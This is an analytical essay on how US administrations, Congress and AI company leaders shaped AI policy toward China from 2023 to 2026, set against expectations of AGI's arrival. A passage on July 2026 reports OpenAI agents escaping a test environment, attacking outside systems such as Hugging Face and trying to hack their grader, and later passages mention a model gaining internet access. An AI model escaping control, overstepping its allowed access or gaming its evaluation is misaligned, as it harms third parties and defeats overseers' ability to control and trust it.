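Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 applied to any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, several times the estimated figure for GPT-4. The company had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and what its safety tests had found. It did not need permission to release the model, and it did not have to stop after a bad test result. The White House said it wanted to make sure AI systems were safe before companies released them.

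The order defined dangerous models as those that could help with biological weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. So officials took loss of control seriously enough to write it into a binding rule. The threshold shows that they expected larger models, but not that they expected AGI by any particular date.

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the order had also called for. He addressed it to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the main economic departments. In it, he made foreign threats to American AI companies a top intelligence priority and told agencies to adopt AI faster, under common rules for managing its risks. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), officials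 said the aims were to keep America's edge over its rivals and to build safeguards that would preserve public trust. In *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the analyst Hanna Dohmen thought part of the motive was to stop rivals such as China from using AI to overtake the United States.

Sullivan's main argument for the safeguards was that they would help the government move faster. He compared them to early railway safety standards, which let trains run at higher speeds because people trusted the system. This argument does not depend on expecting AGI soon. Most of the memorandum's deadlines fell after Biden left office, as the physics organisation AIP pointed out, so it had little time to take effect under him.

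Sullivan's uncertainty about timing seems to have made him wary of detailed rules. In 2025 he said it was hard to be "too dictating" when nobody knew where the technology was going or when. He wanted the government to prepare rules and powers and decide later when to use them. Han and colleagues found roughly the opposite, that a regulator needs to know at least whether advanced AI will come early or late.

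### The talks with China

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on AI risk when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials from the two governments met for the dialogue in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no commitments, and the two sides did not hold another before Biden left office. Sullivan called the Geneva meeting "candid and constructive" and said such talks helped each side understand the risks and correct misperceptions. He also said they did not reduce American concern about China's use of AI for repression and misinformation.

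Six months later, in Lima, the two presidents were more specific. Both affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary included the same point, according to the newspaper Dawn. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan called the affirmation the first such statement by the two countries. He presented AI as an area where their interests aligned, along with climate and counternarcotics.

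The statement required very little, because it did not define human control or provide for inspections, and the United States had already adopted the same principle as policy in 2022. A leader could also support it without expecting AGI, since a much simpler system could give a false warning of attack.

### Did expecting AGI produce this mix?

Older China policy explains most of the Biden administration's chip controls. The first Trump administration had already restricted chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei, and the Biden administration's first chip controls came a month before ChatGPT. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* notes that people inside the leading laboratories believed in scaling laws at the time, but many outsiders did not. Scaling laws are the finding that AI improves predictably with more data and computing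 power. Sullivan's September 2022 speech also covered biotechnology and clean energy, so the wish for a large lead did not depend on a view about AI.

The AI talks also fit the older policy toward China, which Sullivan later summed up as "compete like hell" while keeping the competition from turning into conflict. Under the same policy, Biden and Xi used the 2023 meeting to restore military contacts and agree to cooperate against fentanyl.

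But some officials were thinking about AGI before ChatGPT. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* describes a planning exercise Sullivan organised in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might go, including the possibility that AGI would arrive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the controls to a small group including Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is hostile to the controls, argues that they grew partly out of "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by restricting the hardware it needs. People worried about AI safety had helped to popularise this idea.

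These histories show where the idea came from and who promoted it, but not why Biden approved it. An official could adopt a tool that AI safety researchers had invented and use it for ordinary military competition. Sullivan's account supports a mixed explanation. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the original purpose was to avoid giving a competitor something it could use for military advantage. Language models then made officials "think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". Transformer reports that concern about AGI grew inside the administration after ChatGPT's release.

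So the aim of staying ahead came first, and rising expectations of AI probably helped to widen the controls. The evidence is not conclusive, because officials could also see from the models that made AGI seem closer what AI could already do for an army or a spy agency. Internal papers from 2022 and 2023 could show how much AGI mattered to the people who chose the thresholds.

The later statements fit the theory that leaders who foresee a sudden shift in power try to hold their rival back. In 2025 Sullivan said that he wanted the United States to develop AGI first and that denying China advanced chips would help. Axios reported that Biden's top officials were blunter in private than in public, and always came back to keeping China from getting ahead in AI. Buchanan, who had a short timeline, also favored competition. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) sets out what America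 needs to "win the innovation race".

Sullivan seems to have been less influenced by fear of losing control of AI. He said he took existential risks seriously but found them too "imponderable" to put ahead of cyberattacks and job losses. If he also held that view in office, it would help explain why the administration sought talks without offering to slow down.

### Did the controls undercut the talks?

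China retaliated against the chip controls by restricting American access to critical minerals, as The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) recounts. Chinese officials used the Geneva meeting on AI risk to protest against American restrictions. Critics see a contradiction in asking a rival to cooperate on a technology while trying to deny it that technology.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, raised a version of this with Sullivan. He compared the controls to the American oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor and observed that the justification for them kept expanding. Supporters had first talked about denying China military uses, then about denying it frontier models, and finally about having ten times as many AI agents at work as China. Labenz suggested that to a Chinese leader, this might look like an attempt to hold back China's whole economy.

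Sullivan replied that withholding the most advanced chips is much less drastic than an oil embargo, and that China has export controls of its own. He had seen no evidence that Chinese leaders thought they had to go to war over chips. He also saw a tension between two claims that critics often make together, that the controls are provocative and that they are useless. He said the United States could not allow civilian use of the chips while forbidding military use, because Chinese technology companies work too closely with the military. He thought the United States could compete with China and hold talks with it at the same time, as it had when it negotiated arms control with Moscow while both countries built weapons.

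These answers are more convincing about the risk of war than about the talks. The two claims Sullivan sees as in tension can both be true, because controls could fail to stop Chinese AI and still convince Beijing that American offers are insincere. The Lima statement shows that agreement was still possible under the controls. But the talks produced only one meeting and one sentence about nuclear weapons, and nobody knows whether China would have agreed to more without the controls.

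The Soviet comparison also has a weakness, which Labenz raised. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not what is happening inside a data centre. He asked whether stability would require both countries to give up the pursuit of strategic dominance. Sullivan thought it was too early for such declarations and preferred some ambiguity. That keeps America's options open, but it makes it harder to build the trust needed for mutual restraint.

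### Planning for several futures

Sullivan later developed his uncertainty into a planning method with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The answers combine into eight "worlds". Superintelligence is achievable in four of them, but their advice varies greatly even among those four.

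| Copying breakthroughs | China | What the United States should consider |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | The tightest enforceable chip controls and perhaps a new Manhattan Project; a restraint agreement is plausible but fragile |
| Hard | Not racing | Protecting its lead and slowing down on its own so that safety work keeps up |
| Easy | Racing | Racing "defensively" while strengthening its defences; a restraint agreement is still hard to enforce but more likely |
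| Easy | Not racing | Possibly holding back, at the risk that China is racing in secret |

In the worlds without superintelligence, Sullivan and Feldman worry less about loss of control and more about misuse and about whose systems other countries adopt. If copying is easy and China is racing, they think chip controls offer less benefit and could in extreme cases backfire. They want officials to decide which world is most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous alternatives. Sullivan and Feldman do not say which world they think is most likely.

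The article supports the view that a belief about superintelligence does not settle policy by itself, since America should rush in one world and can slow down in another, depending on what China is doing. But its first question is whether superintelligence is achievable, not when, so arrival in 2028 and arrival in 2045 fall into the same world, although an agreement would have far less time to take hold in the first case. One world can also turn into another quickly. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence, so the chance to slow down safely might disappear when it mattered most.

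## The Trump administration, January 2025 to March 2026

The second Trump administration often spoke of an AI race with China, but the officials who ran its AI policy mostly doubted that AGI was close. They ended Biden's safety reporting rule, let Nvidia sell better chips to China and rejected global rules for AI. Doubt that AGI was close would explain all three decisions, but so would ordinary Republican views on business and regulation.

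Besides President Trump, four people made most of the administration's public statements on AI. JD Vance is the vice president, and Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. David Sacks, a technology investor, was Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, also an investor, was the senior policy adviser for AI. He announced in June 2026 that he was leaving, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

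### What officials said about the pace of AI

Trump talked much more about winning in AI than about when advanced AI would arrive. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, he called it a wake-up call for American industry. In the opening statement of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), he said that new technologies could "reshape the global balance of power" and that the United States had to keep "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. He could have said this whether he expected superintelligence or was thinking mainly of drones and factory software.

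Vance was more specific in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published on 21 May. Asked how likely AI was to transform the economy while he and Trump were in office, Vance replied that people had once expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, but that there were now more tellers than before. He thought truck drivers would keep their jobs and work better hours. When Douthat suggested that this was a relatively slow pace of change compared with other people's predictions, Vance agreed. He was more worried that teenagers would become attached to chatbots, and that people could wake up "very soon" in a world with no cybersecurity.

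Six days earlier, Douthat (2025) had published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a conversation with his previous podcast guest, Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who forecast that AI could dominate the world by 2027. Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, in which case "we're all sort of enslaved" to Chinese AI. He added that the government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI, and hoped that Pope Leo would.

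Vance did not dispute the danger in this answer. He named distrust of China as the obstacle, as the stag hunt predicts for a leader who takes the risk seriously but expects the rival to race. But one reply about a hypothetical emergency is weak evidence of what he believed, and he had just predicted slow economic change. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* criticised him for making an abstract case for AI without engaging with specific downsides. This is a little unfair because he named several, though he proposed no policy for any of them.

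Vance sounded more urgent when he spoke to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. He put the American lead over China at 12 months, maybe two years, and said that "six months is a lifetime" in AI, according to The Blaze. He warned that if China caught up, the United States might never have an edge again, which is a reason to race regardless of when AGI arrives.

Sacks made the most detailed argument against expecting AGI soon. He posted it on X on Saturday 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported it the next day. The full text is in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a blog post that agreed with him. According to Sacks, "doomers" had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He thought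 the opposite was happening:

- The leading models had similar test scores.
- Companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought a rapid take-off would have made impossible.
- Models were becoming specialised in areas such as coding and mathematics.
- People still had to set a model's goals, supply context and check its work.

He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". With five American companies competing, he expected a balance of power between many people and AI systems. He thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power that used safety as an excuse for censorship. He wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

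Most of this evidence concerns whether one company will dominate, not when AGI will arrive. Five companies with similar scores throughout could all reach AGI within a few months of each other in 2028. The absence of a take-off by August 2025 did not contradict Kokotajlo's forecast, which was for 2027. The fourth point is relevant to timing, because a system that needs this much supervision falls short of most definitions of AGI, but Sacks did not estimate how long the need would last.

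Krishnan went further after GPT-5's release, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and a distraction, and was now "effectively proven wrong". GPT-5 did disappoint many people, partly because the several models OpenAI had released since GPT-4 made the last step look small. But a disappointing model in 2025 can refute only predictions of AGI in 2025. Later progress, such as the leap in FrontierMath scores by September 2026, also gives little support to the idea that AI had levelled off.

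None of these statements includes a date. Krishnan's comes closest to rejecting a short timeline, depending on what he meant by "imminent". The officials also disagreed about whether a country that lost its lead could regain it, which matters at least as much as the date. Vance thought a lost lead might never come back, while Sacks saw competitors overtaking each other every few months. If Sacks was right, Vance had less reason to fear falling behind.

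### Safety rules at home

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which effectively ended the safety testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

On 11 February 2025 Vance explained the new approach to foreign leaders and technology executives at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that excessive regulation could kill it (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). The steam engine took many decades to transform the economy, so the comparison suggests that AI is very important but not that its effects will come quickly. The United States and Britain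 did not sign the summit's declaration.

Vance also promised to protect American AI from theft. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, welcomed this. In *Emergency blog post*, he wrote that security might last longer than safety as a political cause, because neither party wants China or Russia to steal American models. He said the hard part would be putting it into practice, for example through security requirements in federal contracts. People who fear misuse and people who want to keep a lead both want secure models, so a politician's support for security does not show which concern is behind it.

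The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, signed by Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI and had to win it as it had won the space race. They expected the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They said nothing about a prize for the first country to cross a capability threshold, which is central to the argument for racing to AGI. They also thought slow adoption by large organisations was holding AI back more than a shortage of good models. Someone who expected AGI in two years would probably have put more weight on the models.

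Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio nevertheless took some risks from advanced AI seriously in the plan. They acknowledged that even experts often can't explain why a model produces a particular output. They proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on methods for controlling AI systems. They said this was needed because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. People worried about loss of control want some of the same research, but for a different reason, and the plan included no measures for what to do if control failed.

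The White House's AI Action Plan called for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to help agencies evaluate AI systems and to bring researchers together at least twice a year. It also called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and warned that the most powerful systems might pose new risks "in the near future". *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) praised this part of the plan. The warning was the closest the plan came to a timeline, but it concerned dangers such as cyberattacks, which can arrive well before AGI. The plan did not restore the requirement that companies report their tests.

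The administration also tried to limit regulation by the states. In the plan, officials proposed to steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules while leaving "prudent" state laws alone. In December 2025 Trump went further and ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios (2026) said the administration wanted a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property, and preferred updating the rules for particular sectors and uses. Sector rules suit a technology that enters hospitals and banks one product at a time, but they work less well for a model whose main danger appears before it is part of a product, such as while its developer is testing it.

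A month earlier, Sacks had warned that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race. Fortune (2026) reported that he equated criticism of the administration's deregulation with wilfully abandoning the race. In Han and colleagues' model, however, regulation helps across the widest range of risks when a race is short, which is a problem for this view. Deregulation is therefore easier to defend for someone who thinks the race is long than for someone who thinks it is nearly over.

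### Selling chips to China

On 17 September 2025 Krishnan told an Axios conference that, for the administration, winning the AI race meant getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share", he said, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested measuring it by counting the tokens, or fragments of text, that AI systems process, although they are hard to count for Chinese systems.

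The administration's chip policy moved in the same direction, but not steadily. In April 2025 the administration blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with Biden's export controls. In May it dropped the limits on chip sales to most of the world that Biden had announced in his last week in office. That summer it agreed to let H20 sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25% share. Yet the Action Plan called for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking tools, to stop China from learning to make its own chips.

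Krishnan defended the sales, arguing that they take revenue from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, and so slow its technical progress. Amodei had told the same conference that such sales are self-defeating because even older American chips help Chinese companies improve the models that compete for the same market.

How soon AGI will arrive affects which of them is right. Suppose selling chips is worth 4 units a year to the United States in revenue and influence, but raises China's chance of reaching AGI first by 5 percentage points, and losing to China would be a loss of 1,000 units. If AGI has a 2% chance of arriving in any year, the expected loss from selling is 1 unit a year (0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000), so selling is better. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 10 units a year, so withholding the chips is better. The two choices are equally good at 8%, which means an average wait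 of 12.5 years for AGI.

If American companies can't sell in China, Huawei has a protected market and more money for research, but it needs years to turn these into better chips. Those chips would come too late to matter if AGI arrived in 2028, but they could be the most important effect of the export controls if it arrived in 2045. A shorter timeline therefore makes today's gap in computing power look more valuable relative to who will be making the world's chips in 20 years.

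Here too, the stakes can matter more than when AGI arrives. If the harm from losing to China is 100 instead of 1,000, selling chips is worthwhile unless the chance of AGI arriving each year is above 80%. Sacks's argument that power will stay spread among many companies mainly implies that this harm would be smaller. He could therefore have come to expect AGI years sooner and still supported chip sales, as long as he still believed that nobody would win outright.

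Axios noted that taking a share of Nvidia's sales works against the administration's own goal. If more money would help Huawei develop faster, it would help Nvidia too. By then Beijing had told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, perhaps because Chinese leaders found Krishnan's argument about Huawei convincing. But if they can shut out American chips whenever they like, the United States can't count on the market share that was supposed to justify the sales.

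Spreading American AI around the world does not require selling chips to China. At the October 2025 conference that Henry and Shattuck summarise, experts agreed with the administration that the winner would probably be the country that put AI to best use. They thought China was ahead in this respect, with more public trust in AI and stronger pressure on ministries and industry to adopt it. But they also said export controls can slow a rival's access to frontier chips, and they advised investing in energy, public trust and adoption at home. A leader who expects AGI to be decades away could agree with these experts and still keep the best chips from China's military, as the Biden administration first set out to do in 2022.

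### Rejecting global governance

At a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, Kratsios said that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. According to the United Nations transcript, he listed "so-called existential risk", social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that endanger progress. He argued that too much regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". As an alternative, he offered an export programme that would help allies build their own AI systems with American technology. He repeated the rejection in New Delhi five months later.

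*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, links this position partly to doubt about large-scale risks that would justify international rules. The position also had a commercial motive, since the administration wanted other countries to adopt American standards along with American products, and an international body might have written different standards.

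Critics replied that the policy would leave the United States badly placed if the doubts proved wrong. Axios (2025) pointed out that America might not belong to any global agreement for dealing with an AI disaster after one occurred. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* argued that effective global governance is a very remote prospect when the president of one of the two AI superpowers rejects the idea and calls it a form of "coercion and dominance".

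Kratsios had not ruled out every kind of agreement. In the speech, he accepted that misuse of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states. He condemned bureaucratic management but praised the "cooperation of statesmen", which could include direct talks between governments, such as those Trump and Xi held in 2026. However, he did not propose talks with China.

### Did doubt about AGI cause the policy?

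Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, thinks the administration's doubts about AI were sincere. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April 2026, the administration saw AI as a normal technology with a lot of growth ahead, and did not believe it would transform society in the strange and uncomfortable ways its creators expected. But Schneider also mentioned the Republican Party's dislike of regulation, its money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the advice of the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen, any of which could have produced the same policy.

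The order of events favours those other explanations, at least for domestic rules. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, more than a year before GPT-5 gave Sacks and Krishnan their best evidence. The two may have held the same views earlier, but their August 2025 posts defended a policy that Trump had already chosen. Their views are more likely to have influenced policy on chip sales, because the administration first blocked the H20 and then changed its mind. But Nvidia had lobbied hard for that change, and Trump wanted the revenue.

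Platformer reports that officials began to consider government review of new models after Mythos showed how well AI could find and exploit software flaws. That change came too soon to be explained by a new ideology or new donors. Officials may have shortened their timelines, but Mythos also posed an immediate danger of the kind Vance had described to Douthat a year before.

### Disagreement in Congress

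Members of Congress see the same models and face the same rival as the White House, so the two can be compared within one country. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would use the same computing threshold as Biden's order, but would require developers to put their models through an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would test for loss of control, among other dangers, and give Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would also prepare options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill gives no date for when that might happen.

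Some House members discussed superintelligence at a June 2025 hearing of the committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified that he expected truly transformative technology by the end of 2026. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and asked what would happen if China, Russia or the United States lost control of it. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, until it was known to be safe. He announced a bill that would require AGI to follow human values and the laws that apply to people.

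Two other Democrats, Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California, took part in the September 2025 forum on AGI at the Capitol. The Federation of American Scientists organised it with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Afterwards the federation listed options such as independent government testing and a central office for AI risk modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The forum's rules kept speakers anonymous, so Foster and Lieu's attendance shows their interest in AGI, but not when they expected it or which options they supported.

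The members of Congress who spoke most seriously about AGI or superintelligence backed stronger rules than the administration. This is only weak evidence that expecting AGI sooner leads politicians to support stronger rules, because none of these members gave a date of their own. They may have been worried about how dangerous AGI would be, whenever it came. Many politicians also supported AI rules without any interest in AGI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, after objections that included concerns about protecting children and artists. Hawley himself often attacked AI companies over harm to children and lost jobs.

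Concern about advanced AI did not make these members softer on China. Foster sponsored a bill in 2025 to make exported chips report their location, to prevent smuggling to China, and Krishnamoorthi opposed sales of H20 chips to China. In January 2025, Hawley proposed a ban on importing AI technology from China or exporting it there that would have been stricter than anything Biden or Trump did.

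## American AI company chiefs

Heads of AI companies put dates on their AI predictions far more readily than politicians do, and they decide how fast the most advanced models get built. Dario Amodei of Anthropic's views are the easiest to follow because he has published his expectations and demands in long essays since October 2024. He thought a substantial slowdown was impossible in January 2026, but by September he was asking AI companies to slow down.

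### Amodei before the summer of 2026

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. He defined it as a system that outdoes Nobel prize winners, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, uses a computer as a remote employee would, and operates at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

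When Anthropic sent the Trump administration its policy proposals in March 2025, Dario Amodei still expected powerful AI as early as 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. The company wanted better security for American models, tighter limits on chip exports and more energy supply. In a submission on Biden's worldwide chip limits, Anthropic said it expected extremely powerful systems within a few years and that it was "therefore crucial" that America keep control of where advanced chips went.

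At home, Anthropic asked for much less. In 2025 it supported state laws in California and New York that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei later explained that nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. But at an Axios conference in September 2025, he put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%.

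In January 2026 Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told an interviewer in Davos that letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China was "crazy" and a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). Six days later he published a much longer argument, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), which put powerful AI as little as one to two years away, though possibly much further. His case against chip sales relied on this timeline. He argued that China was several years behind in making frontier chips and expected those years to be the critical ones for building powerful AI, so he saw no reason to give China's AI industry a "giant boost" during them, a passage that SiliconANGLE (2026) highlighted.

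In the same essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. He thought democracies could slow down slightly if they denied chips to their rivals and used part of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully, which is close to what Aschenbrenner had proposed in 2024. Amodei was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he thought a ban on AI-made biological weapons had some chance because dictators also fear bioterrorism.

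He also said that much stronger action on domestic rules might become necessary, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" than existed in January. Few leaders name such a condition in advance, and knowing his makes his later shift easier to interpret.

In June, two months after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were now "clearly here" and that it was time for binding regulation. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Independent testers would check every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release.

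His timeline had barely changed. He thought powerful AI was likely if current trends held for "a year or two longer". He wanted stricter chip controls, coordinated with other democracies in a coalition that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. He compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He did not ask anyone to slow down. He thought AI might soon become more like nuclear material than aircraft, which would justify harsher measures, but he did not want to act before the evidence supported it.

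Days later, the government used the kind of power he had asked for. It pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. The government acted because of a report of a way around the models' safeguards. Outside experts said the same weakness affected every frontier model.

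### The workers' petition and the July incident

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about the speed of AI development. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. The blogger Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signers wanted the ability to control the pace. This is a smaller demand than an immediate slowdown, and people can support it without predicting when AGI will arrive.

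Many of the signers presumably own shares in their employers and would lose money if the industry slowed, which makes the letter better evidence of sincere concern than a company press statement. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so the signers were hardly going against their employers.

The same month, a group of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the group also tried to hack the software that was grading it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding success, according to Axios.

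### The September essay

On 12 September, Amodei called on companies to improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned days earlier and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

Amodei said two things had convinced him. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July incident. He thought a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds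 of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts, such as the non-profit METR, the same access as employees, so that they can check training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. According to Parekh, Amodei prefers checkpoints based on what a model can do. A model able to escape common test environments, for example, would need certified alignment before release.
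- **Coordination with rivals.** Parekh reports that Amodei considered a ban on AI for biological weapons feasible, and a global testing body possible but hard to enforce. A limit on recursive self-improvement, like the Cold War treaties on nuclear missiles, was just on the edge of possible. A full pause was unlikely any time soon.

Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made "little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he argued that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels, could greatly reduce the risk.

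Amodei accepted that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and he asked Washington to keep that lead large by blocking sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. But in November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. By his own figures, a slowdown in democracies alone cannot provide the extra year or two he wants unless chip controls lengthen the lead or China slows down too.

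### Beijing's reply

Chinese officials responded to the essay within two days, calling it "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony in AI. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes the remark to the commerce ministry, though reports differ on which ministry spoke. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, called the plan a "Cold War playbook".

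The newspaper also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, said Amodei admits that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation but calls for restrictions on chips, computing power and models to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, said an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation.

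Xiang describes the plan accurately, and Amodei would not deny it. Amodei thinks the lead makes a slowdown safe for democracies. To Beijing, the plan looks like an offer to keep China in second place permanently. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept such terms, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to obtain a deal that slows both countries. Salib would therefore bargain with chip controls, whereas Amodei wants to keep them during the talks.

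An angry response to an executive's personal essay is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would accept from another government. Amodei himself later welcomed the incident hotline that the White House announced after that month's summit.

### Pauses and a training delay

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said it had halted both training and evaluation. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

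Anthropic delayed its next model without such an incident. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the disclosure.

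Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of China, six weeks uses up about 12% to 23% of their lead. It is still far less than the extra year or two he wanted in September.

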